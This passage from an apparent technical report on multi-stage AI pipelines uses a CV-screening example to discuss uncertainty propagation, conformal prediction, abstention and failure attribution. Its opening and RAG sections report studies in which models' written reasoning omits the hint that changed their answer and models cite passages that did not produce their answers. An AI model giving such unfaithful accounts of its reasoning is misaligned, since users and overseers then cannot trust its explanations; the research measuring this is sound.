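Sonnet's acknowledgment rates average about 70% when weighted by the number of cases, so its reasoning left out the hint in roughly three of every ten cases where the hint changed the answer. Some models had far lower rates on particular hints. Step-3.5-Flash's rate was 13.9% on consistency hints, and Qwen3.5-27B's was 24.2% on sycophancy hints.

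The two scoring methods differ by 43 points on sycophancy, more than the difference between most types of hint. They may be counting different things. A model can write "the user thinks it's B, but I'll check" and then present B as its own conclusion, and a scorer has to decide whether that counts. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* warns that keyword searches can mislead, because the reasoning may mention a hint that didn't influence it. A percentage from one of these tests therefore means little without the scoring rule.

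Another objection, in the same paper's subtitle, is that a chain of thought "can be faithful without hint verbalization". An explanation may leave out one influence and still report others accurately. A hint might lead a model to look for arguments for B, and those arguments might then determine its answer. On this view, the hint test shows that the stated reasoning is incomplete, which is a lesser fault than being made up.

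Another reply is that these questions are too easy to reveal much about written reasoning. The paper used three question sets, one of them ARC-Easy, with models of at most 8 billion parameters. A model can copy the hinted letter without working anything out, so its written reasoning may have no effect on the answer. On a hard problem with many steps, the model may need to write down intermediate results and read them back. The text is then part of the calculation, so changing a step should change the answer.

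The results of Bu and colleagues' experiment with planted errors fit this argument. Their strict chain recovered far more often when the next call also received the original problem. So the later calls relied heavily on the written message when they had nothing else, and less when they could reach the answer another way.

This makes reasoning on hard tasks more informative, but not complete. A model may need to write down its arithmetic but not why it trusted one figure over another. The argument also offers little help with the CV service's recommendation, because another model has already produced the score, and the language model has only the easy task of turning a low score and its main factor into a sentence.

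### Sources that support an answer and sources that produced it

Many services answer questions using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the service searches for relevant passages and a language model then writes an answer that cites them. A reader who checks a citation normally asks whether the passage supports the sentence. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this *correctness* and separates it from *faithfulness*, which requires that the answer depended on the passage.

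The paper's example is a question about the capital of Germany. A model that can answer without a source can write "Berlin", then look for a passage that agrees and cite it. The citation is correct, but the model would have given the same answer without the passage. The paper calls this *post-rationalization*. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) warns that unfaithful citations could lead people in law and medicine to trust incorrect information.

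Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested what makes a model change which passage it cites. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, a question and five passages, and required one citation per sentence. They then copied four consecutive words from one sentence of its answer to the end of a passage the answer had not cited, and asked again.

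In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words of that answer to a plot summary of an old Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, even though the article about Ledger was still there.

| Question set | Source of passages | Sentences tested | Citation moved to the planted words |
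|---|---|---|---|
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 433 | 14.8% |
| NQ | Wikipedia | 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 319 | 9.1% |
| RAGTruth | Web | 864 | 2.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan describe this as about one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions, which fits two of the three sets. The figure is best read as the share of citations that four copied words could move. A citation that didn't move may still be unfaithful, because the model may have already known the answer. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages might reasonably cite the one with the planted words, since it does contain them. They haven't checked by hand how often this explains a moved citation.

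A more direct test of dependence is to remove the cited passage and ask again. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need that passage. But if two passages contain the same fact, removing either one alone changes nothing, so the tester also has to remove both together.

Their experiment also shows why a change test needs a comparison without the change. In one variant, they planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence, so every answer cited that passage even without the planted words. With the words planted, 79% to 90% of the new answers cited it somewhere, depending on the question set. Without the comparison, this would look like an enormous effect.

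Training a model to find correct answers didn't improve its citations. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same base model, using rewards for correct final answers. None moved its citations clearly less often than the base model, and one moved them 3 percentage points more often on RAGTruth. The test could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more, and it stopped the agents from running their own searches, so smaller improvements or improvements in normal use remain possible. The result is unsurprising because the rewards didn't cover citing the right passage.

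### Testing the misread CV

When the CV's 11 years of experience are misread as 1, the recruiter sees "Experience: 1", the reason "Rejected for little experience" and perhaps a clipping of the page, and each of these needs its own test.

| What the recruiter sees | What to change | Expected result if it is the real basis |
|---|---|---|
| "Experience: 1" | Set the field to 11 and run scoring again | The score rises |
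| "Rejected for little experience" | Change a field the reason doesn't mention, such as the university | The score hardly moves |
| A clipping of one line of the CV | Blank out that line on the scan and run the whole chain again | The experience field becomes empty or changes |

The first test would probably succeed, because experience was the main factor in the score. A plain number such as 1 also can't leak much information. Leakage is more likely if the service passes on a score such as "leadership: 0.62". The builder can round such scores to yes or no, or swap the scores of two applicants with the same true value, and see whether the ratings change.

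A recruiter who corrects only one field may run into the problem that Verghese and colleagues found. Suppose the extraction model also used "1 year" to fill in "Career stage: junior". Changing the experience to 11 would give the scoring model a junior candidate with 11 years of experience, which it might rate lower than a recent graduate. Correcting the transcript and rerunning every later stage is safer, because all the fields that depend on the number then change together.

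The written reason needs two tests because two models produce it. To test the scoring model, the builder can change only the university. If the score changes, the model used something the reason omits. To test the language model, the builder can keep the low score but change the main factor sent with it to "languages". If the written reason still cites experience, the language model is generating a likely reason for rejection instead of reporting the one it received.

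The clipping shows why the line that supports a field may not be the line that produced it. Suppose the CV also contains the line "1 year as team leader". A language model asked to find evidence for "Experience: 1" could well choose that line, and anyone checking the citation would find the same number there. But the field came from the line that says "11 years", so blanking out that line would change the field and blanking out the team-leader line would not.

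The service can avoid this guesswork by looking up the clipping from stored page coordinates. That clipping wouldn't support the claim of one year's experience, so an automatic check for support might reject it. The recruiter still needs to see it, because the mistake is that the field doesn't match the clipping.

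## How sure the service can be after several uncertain stages

A recruiter who reads "Rejected for little experience" may also see a confidence figure beside it, such as 95%. That figure comes from a late stage that receives the fields extracted from the scan, but not the scan itself. It estimates how likely the decision is to be right if those fields are right, but the recruiter wants to know how likely the decision is to be right given that the fields may be wrong.

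A confidence figure is *calibrated* if it matches how often the output is right, so that about 95 of every 100 results marked 95% are correct. The scoring model could be calibrated on correct fields and still report 95% confidence in its result for the candidate whose experience the service misread. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) add in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that calibration alone doesn't make a figure informative. A model that always reports its overall success rate is perfectly calibrated, but the figure doesn't help anyone tell a good result from a bad one.

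The two-stage formula for a chain's accuracy also works for a single CV. Suppose the text-recognition model is 55% sure of its reading. The later stages decide correctly 95% of the time if the reading is right and 5% of the time if it is wrong:

P(right) = 0.55 × 0.95 + 0.45 × 0.05 ≈ 0.55

The screen shows 95%, but the decision has only a 55% chance of being right. The service can calculate the 55% only if the first stage passes on its uncertainty along with the text.

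### What the best reading leaves out

Suppose the text-recognition model gives "11 years" a probability of 55% and "1 year" a probability of 45%. With the other fields unchanged, the scoring model gives 80 points for 11 years and 30 points for 1 year, and the service invites anyone who scores at least 60. On a slightly fainter scan of the same page, the two probabilities swap.

| | Clearer scan | Fainter scan |
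|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 11: 55%, 1: 45% | 11: 45%, 1: 55% |
| Reading passed on | 11 | 1 |
| Score from that reading | 80 (invite) | 30 (reject) |
| Average score over both readings | 57.5 | 52.5 |

When the service passes on only the most likely reading, a small change in the scan moves the score by 50 points, while the average score across the possible readings moves by 5. The fainter scan produces the misread CV described earlier, which scores 30. The recruiter can't tell from that score that the other reading was almost as likely and would have led to an invitation.

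The average score of 57.5 is wrong either way, because the candidate has either 11 years of experience or 1. On the clearer scan, the average would also reject someone who probably deserves an invitation. It is more useful to report both scores, 80 for 11 years and 30 for 1 year.

Recognition software doesn't always supply usable probabilities. *Beyond Recognition* (2026) describes a system for Arabic manuscripts that offers several readings of a line, ranked by score, but doesn't give percentages. Even the top-ranked reading may be unlikely to be correct. To turn such scores into probabilities, a builder would have to compare them with many checked pages.

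The right reading may also be missing from the list. In *Digitizing Nepal's Written Heritage* (2025), a model for old manuscripts flagged 236 pieces of text as doubtful, and the correct reading was among its top three suggestions for 127 (54%) of them.

### Running several readings through the chain

One remedy is to let the later stages work on more than one reading. Finkel, Manning and Ng (2006), in *Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors*, proposed an early version for software that annotates sentences in several steps. They treated the pipeline as a chain of probabilities and drew samples from each stage, instead of keeping only its best output. In the CV service, this would work as follows:

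1. Draw a reading at random according to its probability, so that "11 years" comes up in 55% of draws.
2. Run the extraction model on that reading. If it also gives probabilities, draw one of its outputs in the same way.
3. Run the scoring model and record the decision.
4. Repeat, and report how often each decision came up.

Each sample keeps related fields consistent, just as rerunning the chain from a corrected transcript does.

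With 100 samples, the text-recognition model runs once and the later stages run 100 times. The reported share of invitations then has a typical error of about 5 percentage points. If only one value is in doubt, running each possible reading once and weighting the results takes less computation. But ten doubtful values with two readings each make 1,024 combinations, so sampling soon becomes the practical choice.

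Some speech systems use alternatives with less computation, by having a language model choose among the recogniser's candidate transcripts. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of two competitions, describes mixed results, with less to gain when the recogniser is already strong. Choosing this way can correct some errors, but the next stage still gets one transcript, with no sign that another was nearly as likely.

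Sampling also depends on the first stage giving enough probability to alternative outputs. If the text-recognition model wrongly gives "1 year" a probability of 99.9%, almost every sample will contain the same mistake.

### Combining uncertainty across language-model calls

Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* that research on language models has often measured uncertainty one output at a time. Simply multiplying the confidence figures for a chain of calls can give the wrong overall confidence, even if every figure is calibrated.

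Lin and colleagues show this with one coin flip. Two steps each succeed half the time and correctly report 50% confidence, so multiplying their confidences gives 25%. But the chain succeeds 50% of the time if both steps succeed on heads, and never if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails. As in the two-stage formula, the second step's success rate has to be measured on the cases where the first step succeeded, which gives 0.5 × 1 for the first chain and 0.5 × 0 for the second.

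In tests on ALFWorld, where a language model carries out tasks in a simulated environment, Lin and colleagues found that a run that succeeded at one step tended to succeed at others. Multiplying the steps' average success rates therefore underestimated the reliability of runs longer than a few steps. If a builder multiplies confidence figures and gets a result that is far too high, the individual figures are probably too high, because this kind of dependence would make the result too low. This analysis assumes that one failed step ruins the result, so it doesn't cover agents that detect a failure and retry.

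Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, instead separate the uncertainty that arises at a step from the uncertainty it inherits. For two stages, with intermediate output Z and final result Y, the split is

H(Y) = H(Y | Z) + I(Y; Z)

H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that arises at the last stage, and I(Y; Z) is the uncertainty inherited from earlier stages. If the later stages of the CV service always reach the same decision from the same reading, and the two possible decisions have probabilities of 55% and 45%, then I(Y; Z) is 0.99 bits and H(Y | Z) is zero. Someone who measured only the last stage would conclude that there was no uncertainty.

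The inherited part is hard to calculate exactly in a long chain because every possible output leads to further possible outputs. UProp estimates it from samples:

1. At each step, draw 10 outputs from the model and choose one at random to continue from.
2. Carry on to the final answer, and repeat the whole run 10 times.
3. Measure each step's own uncertainty from the probabilities of its samples.
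4. Estimate what it inherits from how much the previous step's other samples differ from the chosen one.
5. Add the two parts, adjust for the number of steps, and average over the runs.

Duan and colleagues tested whether the resulting figure separates right answers from wrong ones, using the same AUC measure as the leakage studies. They compared it with seven existing methods that measure each step separately and average the results. The table gives averages over five models, all from 2025 or earlier.

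| Task | Best existing method | UProp |
|---|---|---|
| Operating a Linux computer (AgentBench-OS) | 0.748 | 0.771 |
| Questions that need several lookups (StrategyQA) | 0.593 | 0.628 |

UProp did best on average but not for every model, and 0.628 is still a weak signal. When Duan and colleagues removed the inherited part, the AUC on the Linux tasks fell by 4.4 to 6.7 points. That drop probably overstates the inherited part's value, because what remained did worse than a simple average of the steps' own uncertainty. UProp's 2.3-point lead over that average is a safer estimate. When they simulated refusing the least certain answers on StrategyQA, the remaining answers were 76.4% accurate on average across refusal rates, compared with 75.1% for the best existing method.

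UProp's default settings require 100 model outputs per step, so a chain of four calls needs 400 outputs instead of four. Duan and colleagues found that UProp usually still outperformed other methods when it used fewer samples, but they acknowledge that sampling could slow down a real service.

UProp measures how much the outputs vary, not how often they are wrong, so a first call that makes the same mistake in every sample passes on no uncertainty by this measure. Lin and colleagues add that variation can be harmless when several different actions would work.

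### Confidence that a language model states

Asking the language model how confident it is takes much less computation. In the CV service, however, the model that writes the recommendation receives only a low score and the main factor behind it, so even an answer that accurately reflected its confidence would leave out the uncertainty about the scan.

The confidence a model states is unreliable. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The probabilities these models assign to their words distinguish right answers from wrong ones much better. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, suggests that models have learned how people express confidence, not how often their own answers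 are right.

Larger models may be better calibrated, but Lin and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. They cite a 2022 study in which sufficiently large models, when prompted suitably, were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions. They also tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the models' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Some models became overconfident only late in a task, and averaging over all the steps hid this.

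None of this shows how well the strongest models of late 2026 judge their own accuracy. A builder can find out for a particular service by collecting a few hundred stated confidence figures and comparing them with checked results, separately for each stage.

### Sets of answers with a promised coverage

*Conformal prediction* returns a set of answers and promises how often the set will contain the right one. That rate is its *coverage*. For one stage and a promise of 95%, the procedure is:

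1. Collect cases with known answers that the model did not train on, say 99 of them.
2. Give each case a misfit score, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer.
3. Sort the scores and take the 95th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new case, return every answer whose misfit score is no higher than the threshold.

If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to land anywhere in the combined ranking of 100. It falls in the lowest 95 places at least 95% of the time, and whenever it does, the set contains the right answer. The formal condition is *exchangeability*, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change the probabilities. With a threshold of 0.6, the set includes every reading with a probability of at least 40%, so for the clearer scan of the CV it would contain both 11 and 1.

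Now suppose that four stages each miss the right output at most 5% of the time. Write Mᵢ for a miss at stage i:

P(M₁ or M₂ or M₃ or M₄) ≤ P(M₁) + P(M₂) + P(M₃) + P(M₄) ≤ 4 × 0.05 = 0.20

In 1,000 CVs, the four stages would together make at most 200 misses on average. Some of those misses may fall on the same CV, so the number of affected CVs can be lower than the number of misses. All four sets therefore contain the right output at least 80% of the time. This limit, called the *union bound*, holds even if the misses aren't independent.

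A builder could promise 95% for the whole chain by allowing each stage a miss rate of 1.25%, which makes the sets larger. The allowances don't have to be equal. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) similarly divides a total error allowance between finding an object and naming it. *Efficient Conformal Prediction via Cascaded Inference with Expanded Admission* (2020) notes that this kind of correction becomes more conservative as a chain gets longer, especially when its stages tend to succeed or fail together.

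The bound applies to the final result only if each stage processes every candidate in the set it receives. *TRAQ* (2023) does this to answer questions from retrieved passages. It calibrates the answering model on the correct passage, which is valid because the retrieved set usually includes that passage and the model answers from each passage in the set. However, the number of candidates can multiply at every stage. A final set containing both "invite" and "reject" always includes the correct decision, but the recruiter still has to choose between them.

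### Where the promise breaks

The promise breaks when a builder calibrates a stage on correct inputs and then runs it on one best guess from another model. Suppose the extraction model's sets contain the right value 95% of the time when the text is correct. If the text-recognition model misreads 10% of the lines, and no set based on a misread line contains the right value, the coverage falls to

0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%

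The ranking argument no longer works because misread lines tend to have higher misfit scores than correct text, so a new score isn't equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The extraction model's output would not reveal this.

*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) gives an extreme example. If every calibration score is 0 and every later score is 1, the threshold is 0 and the prediction sets never contain the correct answer, whatever coverage the builder promised. The paper is about changing a language model's configuration after calibration, but the argument applies to any change that makes the two groups of scores differ.

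*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models that predict kidney disease. On a different group of patients, the models' sets of possible answers included the correct one for only 22% to 25% of patients, against a target of 90%. Two of the models nearly always gave only one answer, which looked precise but was wrong for about three quarters of the patients.

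*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight supply-chain tasks across the same change of period, the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage fell by less than 1% on some tasks and more than 70% on others. Standard tests detected a change in all eight but gave little indication of which would lose the most coverage. These two studies changed the patients or the period, so they don't show how much coverage a stage loses when it receives another model's output instead of correct input.

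Each stage should be calibrated with the whole chain running, so that it is tested on the output of the stages before it. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) concludes that a model must be recalibrated on new cases when its data changes. An update to the text-recognition model can change the data that every later stage receives, and so invalidate their calibration. If an outside supplier makes the update without telling anyone, the builder may not know that the guarantee no longer holds.

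A builder can also calibrate the whole chain at once. Kotte (2026), in *PASC*, runs calibration cases through every stage, keeps the worst misfit score from each case and sets one threshold from those scores. Every stage's set contains the right output exactly when the case's worst score is within the threshold, so a 95% guarantee covers all the stages together and the builder doesn't need to divide the error allowance among them.

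This requires knowing the correct output of every stage for every calibration case. Kotte's experiments instead compute the scores from each model's own top prediction, so the reported coverage of 96.4% doesn't show how often the sets contained the correct output. The method also can't make a weak chain informative. If the text-recognition model misreads more than 5% of the CVs and passes on only its top prediction, a 95% guarantee may require sets so large that they rule out almost nothing.

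Calibrating only the final result takes less work, since the builder needs correct answers only for the final output. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) describes a conformal set as suitable for a check at the end of a pipeline, but not as a replacement for full probabilities when later stages need to reuse the uncertainty.

Even a valid coverage promise holds only on average over all cases. If 90% of CVs are clean files with 99% coverage and the rest are poor scans with 59% coverage, the service reaches 95% overall. A candidate with a poor scan gets much less protection than that 95% suggests, so the builder should measure coverage separately for each type of document.

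### When to stop and ask a person

A chain can *abstain*, which means that it declines to give a result and sends the case to a person. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) describes the usual rule, which accepts a result if its confidence c is at least a threshold t. Two quantities show how well the rule works:

share accepted = P(c ≥ t)

risk = average loss among cases with c ≥ t

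Suppose a service gets 50 of 1,000 CVs wrong. It sends the 100 least certain results to a recruiter, and 35 of those are wrong. The other 900 contain 15 errors, so the error rate among accepted results falls from 5% to 1.7%. The share of results accepted, here 90%, must be reported with the error rate, because a service could also reach a low error rate by refusing most cases. The paper advises choosing the certainty threshold on one set of cases and testing it once on another. It also advises reporting the reviewers' workload.

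The confidence figure in this rule should account for uncertainty in the early stages. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) does this for document fields by combining several signals into a score, which is used to decide whether a person reviews the field. One signal is how clearly the OCR engine read the relevant part of the page. Another is whether the extracted value appears in the OCR text. Like the Alibaba service's check, this second signal would miss the error in the CV, but a low readability score might catch it.

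High uncertainty doesn't always justify a check. Lin and colleagues argue that the decision should depend on how much the check would improve the outcome:

benefit of checking = expected value with a check − expected value without one

In the example at the start of this section, reading the line on the page would cut the chance of a wrong decision from about 45% to 5%. If avoiding a wrong decision is worth the effort of 50 checks, this check is worth about 20 times the effort it takes. Another candidate might have the same doubtful line but lack a licence the job requires. The service would reject her under either reading, so checking the line wouldn't change the decision. The check could still show that "little experience" is false, so the service should give the missing licence as the reason.

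A chain should flag a result for review when the plausible readings lead to different decisions, and should do so more readily when the decision is hard to reverse. A recruiter can reconsider a recommendation but can't take back a rejection email the service has automatically sent. The service should also hold results for review when it gets a type of document that was missing from its calibration cases, or when someone has changed an earlier model and the builder hasn't yet recalibrated the later ones.

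A request for review should state exactly what is uncertain. A recruiter can answer "Does this line say 11 or 1?" in a few seconds, but "low confidence, please review" may require reading the whole CV. If a page is missing, the service needs to obtain it, because rechecking the existing scan won't help.

Some mistakes will never trigger a check because the text-recognition model assigned high confidence to the wrong digit. The builder has to find those by comparing a random sample of accepted results with the original pages. The same sample shows whether coverage has dropped, which would suggest that the calibration no longer fits the incoming documents.

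## Finding the stage that caused a wrong result

A builder who compares accepted results with the original pages will find that some are wrong. The builder then has to decide which stage to fix, and the person affected may want to know what happened. Researchers call this task *failure attribution*, but they disagree about what makes a stage responsible. Three definitions are in use:

- the first stage whose output deviated from what it should have been
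- the stage whose correction would have made the final result right
- the stage whose failures most often accompany failures of the whole service

Under the first two definitions, the text-recognition model caused the error in the CV whose 11 years of experience became 1. The two definitions can give different answers when a case contains more than one mistake.

### Two mistakes on one CV

Suppose a job requires a safety certificate, and a candidate's CV lists one and 11 years of experience. The text-recognition model reads "11 years" as "1 year". It transcribes the certificate correctly, but the extraction model misses it. The service invites anyone who scores at least 60.

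| What someone repairs | Fields the scoring model receives | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 year, no certificate | 10 | Reject |
| Text recognition | 11 years, no certificate | 25 | Reject |
| Field extraction | 1 year, certificate | 30 | Reject |
| Both | 11 years, certificate | 80 | Invite |

The text-recognition model deviated first, so it is responsible under the first definition. Repairing it alone, however, would leave the candidate rejected.

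Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, give a formal version of the second definition. For each step i in a failed run,

Δᵢ = 1 if correcting step i turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise

They call a step with Δᵢ = 1 a *decisive error* and define the root cause as the earliest one. On this CV, no single repair changes the decision, so no step qualifies as the root cause even though the result is plainly wrong. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that several steps in one failed run may also pass this kind of test, which is why the definition needs a rule for choosing among them.

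Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, add a rule for cases where no single correction is enough: they choose the step whose correction reduces the failure most. If failure is measured by the score, that step is field extraction, because correcting it adds 20 points, compared with 15 for text recognition. The two stages tie if failure is measured by the decision, because neither correction changes it.

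Under the third definition, which stage is responsible depends on other cases. Suppose that among the service's last 100 wrong decisions, the scoring model made a mistake in 55, the extraction model in 40 and the text-recognition model in 30. The scoring model would then be responsible, even though it made no mistake on this CV.

*ASCon* (2026) defines the right answer as a set of faulty agents, along with the steps where each failed and the kinds of failure. For this CV, the set would contain both text recognition and field extraction. This describes the case most accurately, but it doesn't show that both repairs are necessary, which requires testing them together. A chain of four stages has only 16 combinations of repaired and unrepaired stages, so testing them all is feasible.

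Each repair should fix only the stage's own mistake, by supplying what the stage should have produced from the input it received. Replacing the extraction model's fields with the candidate's true details would restore the 11 years as well as the certificate, and the candidate would get her invitation. If repairs like that counted, the last stage would always be responsible, because replacing its output with the right answer always corrects the result.

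### People repairing a captioning service

The most direct way to apply the second definition is to make a correction and run the rest of the chain again. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, did this with a service that writes captions for photographs. It had three separately trained components:

- The Visual Detector lists words for what it finds in the photograph, with a score for each, from a vocabulary of 1,000 words.
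- The Language Model uses those words to write the 500 captions it considers most likely, without access to the photograph.
- The Caption Reranker compares the captions with the photograph and picks one.

Online workers first rated the service's captions for 1,000 photographs. Workers then corrected the output of one component at a time. They added or removed objects and activities in the detector's output. They marked captions from the language model that were badly written or described unlikely scenes, and the researchers removed those captions. The workers who marked these captions weren't shown the photograph, because the language model doesn't receive it either. Workers also chose the best of the reranker's top ten captions.

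After each repair, the researchers ran the remaining components on the corrected output and asked workers to rate the new captions. Each test was in effect an oracle run in which people supplied the upstream output.

| Component repaired | Satisfactory captions | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | n/a | n/a |
| Visual Detector | 68.0% | 10.2 | 18% |
| Language Model | 59.3% | 1.5 | 3% |
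| Caption Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 | 50% |

The service's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker. The experiment was good evidence against that, but it measured where a repair would help most, which can differ from where the mistakes began. The reranker runs last, so a person who chooses the caption in its place can often avoid the effects of earlier mistakes. If nine of the ten captions mention an object that isn't in the photograph, choosing the tenth gives a good result even though the detector was wrong. But for 19.2% of the photographs, most workers found no suitable caption among the ten.

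Nushi and colleagues describe the components as *entangled*, which means nobody can judge one without considering what the others did. In one example, the final caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the photograph. The detector had output "blender" with a low score. The language model then wrote an implausible sentence containing the word, and the reranker selected that sentence despite the low score. All three contributed to the mistake, and any one of them might have prevented it.

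Some correct repairs made the caption worse. In one case, the detector had wrongly listed a computer in a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses. When workers removed the word "computer", the language model, which assigns a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses, wrote a caption about a person. The mistaken word had apparently made the original caption more accurate.

The averages show a small effect of the same kind. Correcting the detector's objects raised the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 69.1%, but correcting its activities lowered it slightly, to 57.1%. Correcting both gave 68.0%, less than correcting objects alone. Both drops amount to only about ten photographs in 1,000, so chance may explain part of them. The language model often couldn't turn the right activities into a sensible sentence and produced captions such as "A woman holding an office". The partial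 corrections to bird attributes described earlier did harm in a similar way, by giving the next model a combination it couldn't handle.

The full set of repairs cost $1,850, or less than two dollars per photograph. Almost half of that went on the language model, which gave the smallest gain. The method also depends on people understanding what passes between the components. They can understand word lists and captions, and the text and fields in the CV service, but they couldn't understand a long list of unlabelled numbers.

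### Consistency checks that need no correct answer

Repairs require someone who knows the right output. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) avoids this requirement with *metamorphic testing*, in which a tester changes an input in a way that shouldn't alter the output and checks whether the output changes. For example, adding light fog to a photograph shouldn't make a model detect new objects in it.

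Each component in the chain has its own checks. If any component breaks one, SETA counts the run as a system failure. It then calculates a *failure contribution* for component i:

FCᵢ = failed runs in which component i broke a check ÷ all failed runs

A component's share of the blame is its failure contribution divided by the total for all components. Suppose 100 runs fail, and an object detector fails a check in 80 of them and a sign reader in 40. Their failure contributions are 0.8 and 0.4, so the detector gets two thirds of the blame and the sign reader one third.

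Chowdhury and D'Souza tested this on a vision system for a railway maintenance vehicle. A detector finds objects in front of the vehicle and sends some of them to one of five classifiers, such as one that reads the limit on a speed sign. The researchers added simulated weather, blur and noise to railway photographs. The inputs activated only two of the classifiers. The table shows some of the scores they report as shares of blame.

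| Change to the photograph | Detector | Speed-sign classifier | Main-signal classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Fog | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Snow | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Impulse noise | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.013 |

The detector scored highest for all ten changes in the published results. But shares of blame should add up to 1 in each row, and the scores in each row add up to between 0.10 and 1.05, so they look more like error rates. The detector also had to pass several checks, on which objects it found, where it placed them and how it labelled them, while each classifier had to pass only one. The extra checks gave the detector more ways to fail, so it would tend to score higher even if it were no less reliable.

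The failure contribution is a correlation and can mislead. If fog shifts the detector's box so that it cuts off part of a speed sign, the classifier may misread the sign. Both components then fail a check in the same run, so both appear responsible, although the classifier might have read a complete sign correctly. SETA also counts a run as a failure even if a later stage prevents the inconsistency from changing the final result.

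The check can't detect mistakes that a component makes consistently, such as a text-recognition model reading "11" as "1" in every version of a scan. In Chowdhury and D'Souza's test of text recognition, two readings counted as consistent if they differed by at most two character edits. Turning "11 years" into "1 year" takes two deletions, so the misread CV could pass even if the model had read the original scan correctly.

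Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that their scores show correlation, not cause. They introduced the scores because the first component to fail a check may not be the cause either. An earlier component may have made a subtle mistake that its checks didn't cover. The scores let a builder find components that react badly to fog or noise with little effort, but they summarize many test runs and don't show what went wrong in any particular case.

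### Naming the faulty step in a log

When a chain consists of language-model calls, another language model can search the whole log for the stage that caused a wrong result. Most research on this studies *multi-agent systems*, in which several language models with different roles take turns. An *agent* is similar to a stage, except that it may take many turns, called *steps*, in one run. In a fixed chain, where every stage runs once, identifying the agent also identifies the step.

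*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual task. Given a log h₁, …, hₙ that ended in a wrong answer, a method has to predict e, the step that people have labelled as the earliest whose error caused the failure. *Step accuracy* is how often the predicted step is e. *Agent accuracy* is how often the predicted step belongs to the same agent as e.

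Much of this work uses Who&When, a benchmark from 2025 with 184 logs of failed runs. Of these, 126 come from automatically generated systems and average about 9 steps. The other 58 come mainly from a hand-built system called Magentic-One and are about 52 steps long by one count.

The benchmark's creators tried three ways of prompting a language model, which *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) summarises. The model could read the whole log at once, judge one step after another, or repeatedly narrow the search to half of the remaining log. Wang, Wu and colleagues give these results for tests in which the model didn't receive the correct answer to the original task:

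| Method | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 59.5% | 15.9% | 48.3% | 5.2% |
| Step by step | 28.3% | 17.8% | 34.3% | 6.9% |
| Halving the log | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

On the short logs, all three methods did worse than chance at identifying the step that caused the wrong result. These figures are now mainly historical, because both the models and the methods have improved.

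*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that the labels themselves are costly and often ambiguous, since finding the decisive step may require specialist knowledge. In an example from Wang, Wu and colleagues, a planning agent listed the conditions for a search, including a walk of at most five minutes, and a web-searching agent ignored them. One could blame the searcher for ignoring the condition or the planner for failing to enforce it. If the label identifies the searcher, a method that identifies the planner gets no credit, even if its answer is reasonable.

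### Causal graphs, simulated corrections and self-audits

CHIEF, the method that Wang, Wu and colleagues propose, turns the log into a graph before looking for the cause:

1. A language model divides the log into subtasks and records what each agent observed, thought, did and produced.
2. It adds links to show which steps used information from earlier ones.
3. It writes acceptance criteria for each subtask and works backwards to find subtasks, agents and steps that didn't meet them.
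4. For each suspect step, it asks whether the step received good input and still produced bad output, or whether the error came from further back.
5. It discards errors that a later step corrected.

CHIEF identified the right step in 24.6% of the short logs using the graph alone and in 52.0% using the full method, which suggests that the later checks matter more than the graph. But CHIEF never reruns anything, so it relies on a language model to infer the dependencies and to estimate whether a correction would have helped.

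DCFA also builds a graph, and then simulates corrections. A language model writes a corrected version of the log using the correct final answer. For each step i, the method joins the corrected log up to that step to the original log after it, and a model predicts how the combined run would end. If Sᵢ measures how close the predicted answer is to the correct one, the credit for step i is

credit = Sᵢ − Sᵢ₋₁

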